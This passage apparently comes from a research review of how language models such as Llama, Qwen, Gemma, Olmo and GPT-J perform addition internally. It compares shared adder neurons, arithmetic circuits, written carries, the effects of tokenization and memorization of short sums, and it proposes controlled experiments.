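Comparing a language model's adder with a hand-designed one first requires knowing whether the model has a single adder. Naganna and colleagues looked for one in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B. They posed the same problems as equations, Python code and word problems, ranked the MLP neurons in late layers separately for each format, and kept those that ranked highly in all three.

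The evidence comes mainly from interventions. Removing the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B quickly ruined performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The researchers then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying activations for at most about 50 neurons per layer repaired over 97% of failed additions and subtractions, while using random neurons repaired almost none.

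The three formats clearly share a late stage that turns a result into an output, but the repair doesn't show that they share the whole calculation. The researchers copied activations at the last token from layer 16 upward, and a probe could already read the answer there from about layer 19, so some of the transplanted neurons may only have passed on an answer that had already been computed. Only 53.9% of the shared addition neurons received the same rule type in all three formats, which also suggests that what they do varies somewhat.

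In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) studied connections throughout the network in three Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They used gradients to estimate each connection's importance and kept the top 2.5%. They tested the resulting circuit by giving every other connection its activation from an altered problem. Circuits for calculating with numerals and with number words were similar, and neither helped much with grammar tasks. The models used a different circuit when asked to spell out an expression instead of calculating it, so the circuit depends more on the task than on the symbols.

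To work out 6 + 2 × 5, a person first picks out 2 × 5. Kisako and colleagues found one circuit for naming that first step and another for calculating the answer, but neither fully supported the other task. They suggest that the models may calculate without a separate parsing step. Their main tests scored only the first token of each answer, which limits what the results can show about longer calculations.

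### Carries written in the text

A language model can also do schoolbook addition in writing, one column at a time. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studies this in three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, using problems with two, four or six digits. The versions were saved after successive stages of training: imitation of example answers, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

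Linear probes read the carries from the activations about equally well in the first and last versions of the model. To test whether changing a carry would change the answer, Dalton paired problems with opposite carries into one column, chosen so that swapping the carry should change a single answer digit. Pushing activations along the probes' directions failed to produce the predicted change. Swaps through a trained map produced the predicted answer in 1 of 64 pairs for the first version and 8 of 64 for the last. Directly patching eight tokens at layer 27 never produced it. These failures don't show that the model has no internal carry, because the carry may be spread over more places than these methods reached.

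The written carries had a clearer effect. Dalton blocked attention to parts of the reasoning while the model continued writing. Hiding only the statement that applied a carry had little more effect than hiding a random statement. Hiding both that statement and the one before it, which usually calculated the carry, changed the corresponding answer digit more often than hiding a random pair, at least in the last version. It also disturbed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing.

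Of the general models in these studies, Olmo comes closest to the schoolbook design, and the resemblance is in the text it writes. The hand-written adder also recovers each carry from its own output, but Olmo can write the carry in words and look it up when producing later tokens. This doesn't contradict the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered immediately and described a method only afterwards.

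### Why small adders are a different case

Tokenization accounts for much of the difference. A model that reads 59 as one symbol has to learn that 59 contains a 5 and a 9, whereas a small adder usually gets the digits separately. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions might not hold for models with one token per digit. The narrow rules and the carry potential may therefore solve different problems, and comparing either with the two-head adder mixes differences in method with differences in input.

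The sums are also short. There are only 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and a large model has probably seen many of them. Dalton searched about 2.6 million of the published examples from the later stages of Olmo's training and found 76 of 98 two-digit test sums, one of 98 four-digit sums and no six-digit ones. Accuracy on two-digit sums therefore can't show whether a model calculates the answers or has memorized them, and even a convincing circuit for these sums may not extend to longer numbers.

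General text uses numbers for much more than addition. In GPT-J, the helix was a better substitute for the real vector than nine principal components were when the task was to subtract 23, but a worse one for multiplying by 1.5. The number vectors must hold something else that multiplication needs. Text also favours the usual way of writing numbers. The reversed format helps small adders, but the last version of Olmo got only 56.9% of sums right in it, compared with 85.9% in the ordinary order. (The two sets contained different sums.)

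Training on ordinary text puts little pressure on a model to add long numbers exactly. A small model built for addition is trained only on sums, often with extra carries, until it almost never fails. In general text, the digits of long sums are a tiny part of what the model has to predict, so an approximate method can persist. Short sums require more precision. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors with an R² of 0.997, but adding along that line got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J itself got over 80%. The line's low accuracy may be why GPT-J also uses circles.

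These error rates come from particular models, several of them old or small, so current models may do better. Their methods may also differ, since Kantamneni and Tegmark expect that models of different sizes could learn different algorithms. Researchers could find out which of these differences matters most by training one small architecture on the same sums several times, changing only the tokens, the share of other text or the length of the numbers, and looking for the helix and the column circuit in each trained model.
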